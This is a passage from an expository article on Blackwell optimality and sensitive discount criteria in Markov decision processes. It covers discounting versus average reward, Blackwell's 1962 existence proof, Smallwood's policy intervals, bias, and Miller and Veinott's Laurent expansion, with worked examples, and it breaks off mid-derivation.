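# Blackwell optimality and sensitive discount criteria in Markov decision processes

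## Markov decision processes and the problem of adding rewards without end

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts repeatedly in an uncertain environment. At each step the agent sees the current state, picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a random next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. Operations researchers use MDPs to plan inventories, repairs and queues. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns how to act from the rewards it receives, the MDP is the usual model of the task. Many of these processes have no natural last step. If a reward in the far future counts as much as one today, the total is then usually infinite for good and bad behaviour alike, so it is unclear what the agent should maximize. Blackwell optimality, bias optimality and the other sensitive discount criteria are attempts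 to define the best behaviour in that situation.

The model dates from the 1950s. Kallenberg, in *Finite State and Action MDPs*, traces it to Richard Bellman's book on dynamic programming, but adds that Lloyd Shapley's 1953 paper on stochastic games already contained one of the basic solution methods, though people recognized this only later. A stochastic game with one player is an MDP, so many experts consider Shapley's paper the first study of MDPs, according to Feinberg and Shwartz in the *Introduction* to the *Handbook of Markov Decision Processes*. Systematic work began with Ronald Howard's 1960 book.

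### States, policies and matrices

An MDP is finite if it has finitely many states and actions, and most of the theory concerns this case. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ earns the reward $r(s,a)$ and leads to state $s'$ with probability $p(s'|s,a)$. The time steps are $t = 0, 1, 2, \dots$, with the first reward at time 0.

A policy is a rule for picking actions. It can depend on the whole history and the current time, and it can randomize. A stationary policy picks the action from the current state alone, in the same way at every time. Feinberg and Shwartz warn that authors disagree on whether "stationary" allows randomization. Here it means one definite action per state unless the policy is called "randomized". A finite MDP has finitely many stationary policies, but the number grows fast with the number of states. Ten states with three actions each give $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ policies.

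Once the agent commits to a stationary policy, the choices disappear and what remains is a Markov chain, a process that hops between states with fixed probabilities. Two objects describe it completely. The transition matrix $P$ has in row $s$ and column $s'$ the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ under the policy. The reward vector $r$ lists what the policy earns in each state. Row $s$ of the power $P^t$ then gives the probabilities of the possible states at time $t$ after a start in $s$, so the expected reward at time $t$ is entry $s$ of $P^t r$. Everything one might want to know about the policy's expected rewards is in the sequence

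$$r,\; Pr,\; P^2r,\; P^3r,\; \dots$$

and the whole difficulty is how to boil this endless sequence down to something that one can compare.

Lewis and Puterman give a simple example in *Bias Optimality*. In state 1, the agent can take action $a$, which pays 100, or action $b$, which pays 1. Both actions lead to state 2, which pays 1 at every step forever. The two policies have the same transition matrix, and their reward vectors are $(100, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$. Action $a$ is clearly better, but it is difficult to find a general criterion that selects it.

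### Discounting and the average reward

Total reward cannot rank the two policies, because both totals go to infinity. After $T$ steps from state 1, the policies have collected $99 + T$ and $T$. Any policy that earns a steady positive reward has an infinite total. A total can also stay bounded but never converge. If the process alternates between two states with rewards 1 and −1, the running total goes 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on for ever. Kallenberg lists both failures, and neither is unusual.

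By about 1960 there were two ways round this. One is to discount. Pick a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 and multiply a reward by γ for each step of delay. The discounted value of a stationary policy is

$$v_\gamma = r + \gamma P r + \gamma^2 P^2 r + \cdots = (I - \gamma P)^{-1} r,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. If no reward exceeds $R$ in size, no entry of $v_\gamma$ exceeds $R/(1-\gamma)$, so the sum is always finite. The mathematics is also kind in another respect: for each fixed γ some stationary policy has the highest discounted value from every starting state at once, even against policies that use the whole history.

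Sometimes the problem itself gives γ a meaning. It may reflect an interest rate $\rho = (1-\gamma)/\gamma$, so that one unit received a step from now is worth $1/(1+\rho) = \gamma$ today. Or the process may stop after each step with probability $1-\gamma$, in which case the discounted value is the expected total reward up to the point where it stops. But often nothing in the problem determines γ. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, call such a discount factor artificial, since the analyst introduces it to keep the sums finite and it is part of the solution method rather than the task, yet the resulting policy can depend heavily on it. Discounting also raises an ethical objection when the rewards are the consumption or welfare of successive generations, because a factor below 1 gives later people less weight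 only because they come later. Jonsson (2020), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems*, notes that concerns about fairness and sustainability have traditionally ruled this out.

The other way round the infinite total, which Howard examined, is to divide by time. The gain of a policy is its long-run average reward per step,

$$g = \lim_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T}\left(r + Pr + \cdots + P^{T-1}r\right) = P^* r, \qquad P^* = \lim_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} P^t .$$

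The limiting matrix $P^*$ always exists, even when the powers $P^t$ keep oscillating. Row $s$ of $P^*$ gives the long-run fraction of time the process spends in each state when it starts in $s$.

The gain leaves out rewards earned in transient states. Under a fixed policy, a state is recurrent if the process, once there, keeps returning to it forever, and transient if the process eventually leaves it for good. Recurrent states form classes in which every state can reach every other and no path leads out. A finite chain has at least one such class. The long-run fraction of time spent in a transient state is zero, so the columns of $P^*$ for transient states contain only zeros, and rewards earned in those states do not contribute to $P^*r$.

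An MDP is unichain if every stationary policy has a single recurrent class, in which case the gain of each policy does not depend on the starting state. It is multichain if some stationary policy has several recurrent classes. The gain of such a policy can depend on the starting state, because that state influences which class the process ends up in.

In the example of Lewis and Puterman, state 1 is transient under both policies, and both have gain 1, so an agent that maximizes average reward has no reason to prefer 100 to 1. They call this criterion "underselective" because too many policies come out as optimal. They also imagine a warehouse manager who knows which reordering rules have the lowest average cost. The manager could order in any way for any finite time, then switch to one of those rules and still achieve the optimal average. If the rewards belong to generations, the rewards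 of any finite number of generations have no effect on the average, so this criterion does not help someone who gave up discounting because it seemed unfair. *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, a 2026 paper on learning in MDPs, makes a similar complaint, describing average gain as "often too asymptotic".

In 1960 the choice was between discounted reward, which requires an arbitrary discount factor, and average reward, which is unaffected by temporary gains or losses. The statistician David Blackwell wrote in the abstract of *Discrete dynamic programming* (1962), reprinted in Celebratio Mathematica, that Howard had solved the discounted problem, and that the undiscounted case, which Howard had also studied, was "substantially more difficult". Blackwell treated the undiscounted case as a limit of discounted problems.

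### Two ways of averaging a sequence

Why should a limit of discounted problems have anything to do with long-run averages? The connection is older than MDPs and comes from the theory of divergent series. Take the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, …, which has no limit. Its running averages are 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2, …, and these converge to 1/2. That number is the Cesàro limit of the sequence. Alternatively, give the term at time $t$ the weight $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$. These weights add up to 1, so the result is again an average, one that leans towards the early terms:

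$$(1-\gamma)(1 + \gamma^2 + \gamma^4 + \cdots) = \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma^2} = \frac{1}{1+\gamma}.$$

As γ goes to 1, the weights become more nearly equal and the average tends to 1/2, which is the Abel limit. The gain is a Cesàro limit of expected rewards, and $(1-\gamma)v_\gamma$ is the corresponding Abel average.

Bishop, Feinberg and Zhang (2013), in *Examples concerning Abel and Cesàro limits*, describe how the Abel and Cesàro averages of a sequence can differ. If the sequence is bounded, the Abel averages oscillate in the limit within the range of the Cesàro averages. By a theorem of Hardy and Littlewood, if the Abel limit of a bounded sequence exists, the Cesàro limit also exists and equals it. When neither limit exists, the ranges can differ. Consider a sequence that is 0 from time $k!$ up to time $2k!$, for each $k$, and 1 otherwise. Its Cesàro average repeatedly falls to about 1/2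 by the end of a long block of zeros and climbs back to nearly 1 before the next block starts. The Abel averages also keep returning close to 1, but their low points approach 3/4.

An agent can produce exactly this sequence in an MDP with a single state and two actions, one paying 1 and the other 0, simply by switching actions at the right times. So even in the smallest MDP a policy that watches the clock may have no gain in the strict sense. Stationary policies in finite MDPs cause no such trouble. For them both limits exist and agree:

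$$g = \lim_{\gamma\to1}(1-\gamma)\,v_\gamma .$$

Bishop and colleagues also cite Feinberg's 1980 result that, with finitely many states, the best achievable average is the same for upper and lower limits of both Cesàro and Abel averages.

Since $P^*P = P^*$, multiplying the equation $(I-\gamma P)v_\gamma = r$ by $P^*$ gives $(1-\gamma)P^*v_\gamma = g$ for every $\gamma$ below 1, not only in the limit. In a unichain MDP, drawing the starting state according to a policy's own long-run frequencies therefore gives an expected discounted value of $g/(1-\gamma)$, so ranking policies by this value is the same as ranking them by gain. Any further information in the discounted value concerns the agent's particular starting state.

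Multiplying the discounted values by $1-\gamma$ removes that information in the limit as $\gamma$ goes to 1. In Lewis and Puterman's example, the two policies' discounted values from state 1 are $100 + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$ and $1 + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. They differ by 99 at every discount factor, because the policies earn different rewards only at time 0. Multiplying by $1-\gamma$ turns this difference into $99(1-\gamma)$, which goes to 0 as $\gamma$ goes to 1.

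One can also apply these averages to running totals instead of single rewards. The rewards 1, −1, 1, −1, … have the running totals 1, 0, 1, 0, …, whose Cesàro limit is 1/2, so 1/2 is a reasonable value for the sum even though it does not converge. Discounting gives the same value in the limit, since $1 - \gamma + \gamma^2 - \cdots = 1/(1+\gamma)$ tends to 1/2 as $\gamma \to 1$. The two agree because the discounted sum of the rewards equals $(1-\gamma)(S_0 + \gamma S_1 + \gamma^2 S_2 + \cdots)$, where $S_t$ is the total up to and including time $t$, and this is an Abel average of the running totals. The bias of a policy, which measures the rewards that the gain does not capture, is defined using this kind of averaging.

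### Four choices with the same gain

A slightly richer example shows how many distinctions a criterion may have to make. From a start state, the agent chooses one of four options: (a) a reward of 0.9 now, (b) a reward of 1 after one step, (c) a reward of 1 after two steps, or (d) no reward. Every path then leads to an end state where the reward is 0 forever.

To write this as an MDP takes four states: start, wait, pay and end. Choice (a) earns 0.9 and goes straight to the end state, and (d) does the same for a reward of 0. Choice (b) earns 0 and goes to the pay state, which pays 1 and leads to the end. Choice (c) earns 0 and goes to the wait state, which pays 0 and leads to the pay state. Only the start state offers a choice, so there are four stationary policies. With the states in the order start, wait, pay, end, policy (b) has

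$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&1&0\\ 0&0&1&0\\ 0&0&0&1\\ 0&0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad r = \begin{pmatrix}0\\0\\1\\0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad Pr = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\\0\\0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad P^2r = \begin{pmatrix}0\\0\\0\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The top entries of these vectors are 0, 1, 0, the rewards that the agent expects at times 0, 1 and 2.

Under each of the four policies, the end state is the only recurrent state and the other three are transient, so the MDP is unichain. The process always reaches the end state within three steps, so every row of $P^*$ is $(0,0,0,1)$ under every policy, and the gain $P^*r$ is the end state's reward, 0.

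| Choice | Rewards at times 0, 1, 2, 3, … | Total | Average over the first $T \ge 3$ steps | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | 0.9, 0, 0, 0, … | 0.9 | $0.9/T$ | 0 |
| (b) | 0, 1, 0, 0, … | 1 | $1/T$ | 0 |
| (c) | 0, 0, 1, 0, … | 1 | $1/T$ | 0 |
| (d) | 0, 0, 0, 0, … | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four are optimal for average reward, including the choice of nothing. This matters because an end state with reward 0 is the common way to fit a task that finishes, such as a game, into a model that runs forever. As Dewanto and Gallagher point out, every stationary policy in such a model has gain 0, so average reward does not distinguish a won game from a lost one.

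Here the plain total exists, and it ranks (b) and (c) above (a), and (a) above (d). It cannot separate (b) from (c), which differ only in timing. It also works only because the end state gives a reward of 0. If that state gave a reward of 1 per step, all four totals would be infinite, although the agent's reasons for preferring one choice to another would not have changed.

Discounting separates the four, with values $0.9$, $\gamma$, $\gamma^2$ and $0$, but the best choice depends on the discount factor. At $\gamma = 0.8$ it is (a), with value $0.9$ against $0.8$ for (b). At $\gamma = 0.95$ it is (b), with value $0.95$. Without an interest rate or a chance that the process will end suddenly, there is no basis for choosing either value of $\gamma$.

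The later criteria aim to distinguish between such policies without fixing a discount factor. Kallenberg mentions that this can be done by letting the discount factor tend to 1 or by using subtler kinds of averaging. Blackwell's 1962 paper used the first approach.

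## 1962: Blackwell's theorem on discount factors close to one

For each discount factor γ below 1, a finite MDP has an optimal stationary policy, which may change as γ rises towards 1. Blackwell proved in 1962 that in every finite MDP, some stationary policy is optimal for all discount factors from a certain point up to 1. Once γ passes that point, an agent can keep the same policy even as it cares more and more about the future.

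### Optimal and nearly optimal policies

Write $V_\gamma(s)$ for the highest discounted value that any policy can achieve from state $s$. Blackwell called a policy π optimal if there is some $\gamma_0 < 1$ such that

$$v^\pi_\gamma(s) = V_\gamma(s) \quad\text{for every state } s \text{ and every } \gamma \text{ in } [\gamma_0, 1).$$

Later writers call such a policy Blackwell optimal. The same policy must be optimal at every γ in the interval.

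Blackwell also defined a weaker notion, near optimality, which is now called bias optimality. Sladký (1974) describes both notions in *On the Set of Optimal Controls for Markov Chains with Rewards*. A policy is nearly optimal if, from every state, its shortfall $V_\gamma(s) - v^\pi_\gamma(s)$ goes to 0 as γ goes to 1. This is still a demanding condition, because the discounted values usually grow like $1/(1-\gamma)$. In Lewis and Puterman's example, two policies have the same gain, but their values differ by 99 at every discount factor. Near optimality excludes any such fixed gap.

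The four choices of the previous section, with discounted values 0.9, $\gamma$, $\gamma^2$ and 0, show that these notions differ. Choice (a) is best when $\gamma < 0.9$, (a) and (b) tie at $\gamma = 0.9$, and (b) is best when $\gamma > 0.9$, so (b) is Blackwell optimal with $\gamma_0 = 0.9$. Choice (c) is never best for $\gamma$ strictly between 0 and 1, but it is nearly optimal because its shortfall against (b), $\gamma - \gamma^2 = \gamma(1-\gamma)$, tends to 0 as $\gamma$ tends to 1. The shortfall of (a) tends to 0.1 and that of (d) to 1, so neither is nearly optimal, although all four choices have the same gain.

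### Why not let the horizon grow instead?

A more obvious approach to an endless problem, solving it for $T$ steps and letting $T$ grow, can fail to produce a policy that is optimal for all long horizons. In an example from the textbook chapter *Markov Decision Problems*, an agent in state 1 can stay for a reward of 5, or leave for a single reward of 10 and then receive 2 per step for ever. With $T$ steps to go, the best plan is to stay $T-1$ times and leave at the last step, for a total of $5T+5$. With $T+1$ steps to go, it is best to leave one step later, so no policy is optimal for two different horizons.

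The discounted problem has no last step for the agent to exploit. Staying for ever is worth $5/(1-\gamma)$, and leaving at once is worth $10 + 2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Staying is worth at least as much as leaving at once exactly when $\gamma \ge 5/8$. Leaving later is no better, because an agent still in state 1 faces the same problem as at the start. Staying for ever is therefore optimal for every $\gamma \ge 5/8$.

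### The existence proof

In *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs via the Blackwell Discount Factor*, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) give a version of the proof that needs only linear algebra and a fact about polynomials. They remark that it is not well known.

Take a stationary policy with transition matrix $P$ and reward vector $r$. Its discounted value solves the linear system $(I - \gamma P)\,v_\gamma = r$. By Cramer's rule, each entry of the solution is a ratio of two determinants:

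$$v_\gamma(s) = \frac{\det A_s(\gamma)}{\det (I - \gamma P)},$$

where $A_s(\gamma)$ is the matrix $I - \gamma P$ with column $s$ replaced by $r$. A determinant is a sum of products of matrix entries, and the entries here are constants or linear in γ. Both determinants are therefore polynomials in γ, and the value is a rational function, meaning a ratio of polynomials. The denominator is never 0 for γ in $[0,1)$, so the function is also continuous there. For choice (b) and the start state, the numerator is $\gamma(1-\gamma)$ and the denominator is $1-\gamma$, which gives the value γ as it should.

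The difference between the values of two stationary policies from the same state is also a rational function of the discount factor, and it is 0 only where its numerator is 0. A polynomial that is not identically 0 has finitely many roots, so the two values are equal either at every discount factor or at only finitely many. With $N$ states the numerator has degree at most $2N-1$, so in a model with ten states, two policies whose values are not always equal can tie at no more than 19 discount factors.

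There are finitely many stationary policies and states, so there are finitely many such differences. Each difference that is not identically 0 has a largest root below 1, if it has any roots there. Let $\bar\gamma$ be the maximum of these largest roots. It is below 1 because it is the maximum of a finite set of numbers below 1. No difference changes sign between $\bar\gamma$ and 1, because a continuous function would have to pass through 0 to do so. The ranking of the stationary policies from each state therefore stays the same for all discount factors in this interval.

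Let γ be any discount factor between $\bar\gamma$ and 1, and let π be a stationary policy that is optimal at γ. Then π is at least as good as every other stationary policy from every state. Since the ranking no longer changes above $\bar\gamma$, the same is true at every discount factor between $\bar\gamma$ and 1. Therefore π is Blackwell optimal, provided that only stationary policies need to be considered.

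They are, for a reason that has nothing to do with γ being large. Hordijk, Dekker and Kallenberg (1985), in *Sensitivity-Analysis in Discounted Markovian Decision Problems*, list the necessary facts. For a fixed γ, the optimal values solve the equation

$$V_\gamma(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\, V_\gamma(s') \Big].$$

The reward for any action in state $s$ is therefore at most $V_\gamma(s)$ minus $\gamma$ times the expected value of $V_\gamma$ at the next state. When we multiply this inequality by $\gamma^t$ for the reward at time $t$ and sum over all times, the terms on the right cancel in pairs and leave $V_\gamma(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. No policy can earn more than that, even if it depends on the whole history and randomizes. An agent who always takes a maximizing action earns exactly $V_\gamma(s_0)$. The maximizing actions depend only on the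 current state, so one stationary policy achieves the maximum from every starting state.

The proof never has to compare history-dependent policies with each other. This helps because their values need not be rational functions of the discount factor and can cross infinitely often as it approaches one. In the one-state MDP of the previous section, suppose a policy randomizes to earn 7/8 per step on average. The discounted average of the policy that switches between ever longer blocks of 1s and 0s rises above and falls below that policy's infinitely often. Always taking the action that pays 1 is better than both.

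Brown University's lecture notes *Blackwell Optimality* prove the theorem by contradiction. Since there are finitely many stationary policies, some policy $u$ must be optimal along a sequence of discount factors increasing to 1. If $u$ were not optimal for all discount factors close enough to 1, some other policy would be strictly better from a fixed state along a second sequence increasing to 1. The difference between the two policies' values at that state would then have infinitely many roots without being identically 0, which is impossible because it is a rational function of the discount factor. This argument is shorter, but it does not produce the number $\bar\gamma$.

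In either form, the proof relies on a finite list of candidates. The proof fails, for example, in the risk-sensitive models that Pitera and Stettner (2026) study in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*, where optimal discounted policies are often not stationary. In *Blackwell Optimality in Markov Decision Processes with Partial Observation*, Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille construct a two-state model in which the agent cannot see the state and the theorem itself fails.

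### Smallwood's intervals

The same reasoning applies to all discount factors in $[0,1)$. The roots of all the differences divide this range into finitely many intervals, and the ranking of the policies is constant between neighbouring roots. Each interval therefore has a stationary policy that is optimal throughout it, and the policy for the last interval is Blackwell optimal.

Smallwood (1966), in *Optimum Policy Regions for Markov Processes with Discounting*, developed this into a procedure, because analysts often do not know the discount factor precisely and want to know whether the uncertainty affects the decision. Smallwood showed how to find the discount factor at which two policies are equally good, and how to use this to map the optimal policy over any range of discount factors.

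Howard's taxicab problem is a good test case. In the version that Hordijk and colleagues use, there are three states with two actions each:

| State | Action | Probability of moving to states 1, 2, 3 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 8 |
| 1 | 2 | 1/16, 3/4, 3/16 | 2.75 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 16 |
| 2 | 2 | 1/16, 7/8, 1/16 | 15 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 1/8, 3/4, 1/8 | 4 |

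Action 1 gives a higher immediate reward than action 2 in every state, but action 2 makes a move to state 2, where the rewards are highest, much more likely. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, so action 1 is best in every state.

State 2 is the first in which patience pays, because there action 2 costs only 1. Let $v_1, v_2, v_3$ be the values of the policy that always takes action 1. In state 2, the two actions tie when the loss of 1 equals the discounted benefit of a better next state:

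$$1 = \frac{7\gamma}{16}\big[(v_2 - v_1) + (v_2 - v_3)\big].$$

Solving the linear system for this policy shows that the bracket equals $68/(4+\gamma)$, and the tie is therefore at $\gamma = 16/115$, or about 0.139. Repeating the calculation with each new policy gives the complete list:

| Discount factor | Best action in states 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.139 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0.139 to 0.524 | 1, 2, 1 |
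| 0.524 to 0.789 | 1, 2, 2 |
| 0.789 to 1 | 2, 2, 2 |

Four of the eight stationary policies are never needed. Taking action 2 in every state is Blackwell optimal, and knowing only that γ lies between 0.8 and 0.99 is enough to choose a policy.

Similar intervals can appear in models with infinitely many states, which Blackwell's theorem does not cover. The Brown notes give J. M. Harrison's example of a single server with two classes of customers, who earns more from class 1. The server cannot interrupt a job, so serving a class 2 customer may keep a class 1 customer waiting. If the system is stable, then at any interest rate it is optimal either to serve class 1 first and class 2 only when no class 1 customer is waiting, or never to serve class 2. The first rule is optimal for all interest rates close to 0.

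### The link to average reward

A Blackwell optimal policy also has the highest gain. Suppose π is Blackwell optimal and π′ is any other stationary policy. For all γ close enough to 1,

$$(1-\gamma)\,v^\pi_\gamma(s) \;\ge\; (1-\gamma)\,v^{\pi'}_\gamma(s),$$

and as γ goes to 1 the two sides tend to the gains of π and π′. The inequality survives the limit. Near optimality is enough for this conclusion, because a shortfall that vanishes still vanishes after multiplication by $1-\gamma$.

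The converse fails because a strict inequality can become an equality in the limit. In the four-choice example, doing nothing has the highest gain, 0, but is worse than (b) at every positive discount factor.

Blackwell's theorem therefore gives a second proof that some stationary policy maximizes the gain among all stationary policies, and it selects one that also does well in the transient states. The abstract in Celebratio Mathematica seems to refer to this when it describes the results as "slightly beyond those of Howard, though still not complete".

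### Finding the policy and the last crossing

The incompleteness was partly computational. Sladký calls Blackwell's existence proof nonconstructive. One could in principle turn the argument with $\bar\gamma$ into a method by finding the roots of every difference, but ten states with three actions each already give about 1.7 billion pairs of stationary policies, and each pair has a difference for each of the ten starting states. Blackwell did give an algorithm for nearly optimal policies, which works in special cases. His paper also contained the start of a better approach. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that it split the discounted value into the gain divided by $1-\gamma$, the bias, and an error that goes to 0. The first two are the leading terms of the series in the interest rate that Miller and Veinott later used for a constructive proof.

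The proof also does not show how close to 1 the discount factor has to be. The number $\bar\gamma$ can be larger than necessary, because it also depends on where inferior policies change rank among themselves. In the four-choice example, the last crossing is between (a) and (c), at $\sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.949$, but (b) is the best choice for every discount factor above 0.9.

More seriously, the optimal policy can change for the last time at a discount factor arbitrarily close to 1. If only the immediate reward in (a) changes, from 0.9 to 0.999999, choice (b) is still Blackwell optimal, but only from γ = 0.999999 onwards. An agent who uses γ = 0.99999 as an approximation to 1 will therefore choose (a). Any bound on the discount factor at which the last change occurs must depend on the rewards and probabilities as well as the numbers of states and actions, as does the bound that Grand-Clément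 and Petrik derived for models with rational data.

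## 1966–1974: Bias optimality and Veinott's n-discount hierarchy

Blackwell proved that some policy stays optimal as γ goes to 1, but his proof gives no practical way to recognize one. Much of the later progress came from Arthur Veinott, an operations researcher at Stanford. Sladký credits Veinott with a general algorithm for nearly optimal policies in 1966 and, together with Bruce Miller, with a constructive proof of Blackwell's theorem in 1969.

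Miller and Veinott used a power series in the interest rate ρ that begins with the gain and the bias. Its later terms give in full the error that Blackwell had left after those two. Later in 1969, Veinott used the terms of the series to define a sequence of optimality criteria, ranging from highest gain to Blackwell optimality.

### The deviation matrix and the bias

The limiting matrix $P^*$ contains the long-run fraction of time that a policy spends in each state. To value what happens before the process settles into those fractions, one needs a second matrix, the deviation matrix

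$$D = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} (P^t - P^*) = (I - P + P^*)^{-1} - P^* .$$

The entry of $D$ in row $s$ and column $s'$ is the expected number of visits to $s'$ after a start in $s$, minus the number expected if visits occurred at their long-run rate from the start. If the chain is periodic, the partial sums oscillate and $D$ is their Cesàro limit. The formula with the inverse holds in either case.

For choice (b) in the four-choice example, the process reaches the end state within two steps, so $P^2 = P^*$ and the sum has only two terms that are not zero. With the states in the order start, wait, pay, end,

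$$D = I + P - 2P^* = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&1&-2\\ 0&1&1&-2\\ 0&0&1&-1\\ 0&0&0&0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first row describes a process that begins in the start state. It spends one step there and one in the pay state, so it spends two fewer steps in the end state than a process that begins there.

The bias of a policy is the vector

$$y_0 = Dr = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} (P^t r - g),$$

the total by which the expected rewards exceed the gain. For choice (b) it is $(1, 1, 1, 0)$. In Lewis and Puterman's example, where the first reward is 100 or 1, the biases from state 1 are 99 and 0.

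A higher bias makes a policy better only among policies with the same gain. In the earlier model, an agent can stay for a reward of 5 per step, or leave for a single reward of 10 and then get 2 per step. Staying has gain 5 and bias 0. Leaving has gain 2 and bias 8, because the first reward exceeds the later average by 8, but it is much worse in the long run. A policy is bias optimal if it has the highest gain from every state and, among the policies with that gain, the highest bias from every state.

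### Deriving the Laurent expansion

Replace γ by $1/(1+\rho)$ in the equation $(I - \gamma P)v_\gamma = r$ and multiply by $1+\rho$:

$$(\rho I + I - P)\,v_\gamma = (1+\rho)\,r .$$

Solving the equation for small $\rho$ requires inverting the matrix on the left. This matrix has no inverse at $\rho = 0$, because $I - P$ maps every constant vector to 0, so the solution can grow without bound as $\rho$ approaches 0.

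We split the reward vector into $P^*r$ and $(I-P^*)r$. Since $PP^* = P^*$, the matrix on the left multiplies $P^*r$ by ρ, and dividing by ρ undoes this.

For the second part, use the identity $(I-P)D = I - P^*$, which follows from the series for $D$ because neighbouring terms cancel. A first guess at the solution is $Dr$. Multiplying it by $\rho I + I - P$ gives $(I-P^*)r + \rho Dr$, which is correct except for the extra $\rho Dr$. Subtracting $\rho D^2 r$ from the guess removes that error but introduces a new one, $-\rho^2D^2r$. Adding $\rho^2D^3r$ removes this in turn, and so on. If ρ is small enough the errors go to 0, and the result is

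$$v_\gamma = (1+\rho)\left(\frac{y_{-1}}{\rho} + y_0 + \rho\, y_1 + \rho^2 y_2 + \cdots\right), \qquad y_{-1} = P^*r, \quad y_k = (-1)^k D^{k+1} r \ \text{ for } k \ge 0.$$

This is Miller and Veinott's Laurent series expansion, a power series that also contains negative powers. The coefficient $y_{-1}$ is the gain and $y_0$ is the bias.

For choice (b), applying $D$ repeatedly to $r$ gives start-state entries of 1, 2, 3, …. The series is therefore $(1+\rho)(1 - 2\rho + 3\rho^2 - \cdots)$, which equals $1/(1+\rho)$, or γ, as expected.

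How small ρ must be depends on how quickly the process settles. Suppose a state pays 1 per step, and the process leaves it with probability $p$ at each step for an end state that pays 0. The value is

$$\frac{1+\rho}{p+\rho} = (1+\rho)\left(\frac1p - \frac{\rho}{p^2} + \frac{\rho^2}{p^3} - \cdots\right),$$

and the series converges only for $\rho < p$. If the process stays a thousand steps on average, the expansion is valid only for interest rates below 0.001, and each coefficient is a thousand times as large as the one before. Sladký gives a general condition that is enough for convergence: ρ must be below $1/\|Z\|$, where $Z = (I-P+P^*)^{-1}$ and $\|Z\|$ is its largest row sum of absolute values.

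### What the coefficients measure

The meaning of the later coefficients is easiest to see for a single reward of 1 at time $t$. Its discounted value is

$$\gamma^t = (1+\rho)\,(1+\rho)^{-(t+1)} = (1+\rho)\left(1 - (t+1)\rho + \frac{(t+1)(t+2)}{2}\rho^2 - \cdots\right).$$

It thus adds 1 to $y_0$ whenever it arrives, but adds $-(t+1)$ to $y_1$, so the later it arrives, the lower $y_1$ is. The same weights apply to an endless stream if one first subtracts the gain from each reward. Cao and Zhang (2005), in *The nth-Order Bias Optimality for Multi-chain Markov Decision Processes*, derive the formula

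$$y_1 = -\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} (t+1)(P^t r - g)$$

for aperiodic chains. Between two policies with the same gain and bias, the one with the higher $y_1$ collects its excess rewards earlier. A loan without interest is a simple case. Receiving 1 now and paying it back one step later has a total of 0, so its bias is 0, but $y_1 = -1 + 2 = 1$.

The next coefficient, $y_2$, reflects how widely the rewards are spread over time. Two rewards of 1 at times 0 and 2 have the same total and the same average date as a single reward of 2 at time 1. Their discounted values are $1 + \gamma^2$ and $2\gamma$. The first is larger by $(1-\gamma)^2$, so the spread-out pair is worth more at every discount factor below 1. Its $y_2$ is 7, compared with 6 for the single reward. Higher coefficients depend on finer features of the timing and have little everyday meaning.

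One can also calculate the coefficients from a chain of linear equations without forming $D$:

$$g = Pg, \qquad g + y_0 = r + P y_0, \qquad y_{k-1} + y_k = P y_k \ \text{ for } k \ge 1.$$

In the second equation, the bias of a state equals the reward there, minus the gain, plus the expected bias of the next state. This does not determine $y_0$ uniquely, because adding the same constant to every entry gives another solution. Cao and Zhang call any solution a potential and reserve the word "bias" for the one with $P^*y_0 = 0$, meaning that its entries average to 0 when weighted by the policy's long-run state frequencies. The next equation in the chain has a solution only if this condition holds.

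The choice between two policies can depend on that constant. Suppose that in state 1 an agent can do nothing and stay, or borrow one unit and move to state 2, where it must repay the unit and return to state 1. Both policies have gain 0. Setting the value of state 1 to 0 in the second equation gives state 2 the value −1 under both policies, so their potentials are identical. But their biases are $(0, -1)$ for doing nothing and $(1/2, -1/2)$ for always borrowing. Starting from state 1, the borrower's running total alternates between 1 and 0, so it holds one unit half the time, and borrowing is bias optimal. Borrowing is also better under discounting, since its value from state 1 is $1/(1+\gamma)$, compared with 0 for doing nothing.

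### Veinott's definition

Veinott called a policy π* n-discount optimal, for $n = -1, 0, 1, \dots$, if

$$\liminf_{\gamma \to 1}\; (1-\gamma)^{-n}\left[v^{\pi^*}_\gamma(s) - v^{\pi}_\gamma(s)\right] \ge 0 \quad\text{for every policy } \pi \text{ and every state } s.$$

For $n = -1$, the difference between the two values is multiplied by $1-\gamma$, which shrinks it. For positive $n$ the factor enlarges the difference, so even an advantage that vanishes as $\gamma$ goes to 1 can count. The definition uses a lower limit because the difference can keep oscillating as $\gamma$ goes to 1 when a policy depends on the history.

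Blackwell's theorem reduces all these comparisons to one, because no policy does better than a Blackwell optimal policy once γ is close enough to 1. So a policy is n-discount optimal exactly when its shortfall from the highest value $V_\gamma(s)$, divided by $(1-\gamma)^n$, goes to 0 as γ approaches 1, for every starting state $s$. With $n = 0$, this is Blackwell's definition of near optimality.

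For stationary policies the Laurent expansion gives a test that needs no limits. The difference between the two values is

$$(1+\rho)\sum_{k=-1}^{\infty}\rho^k\left[y_k^{\pi^*}(s) - y_k^{\pi}(s)\right].$$

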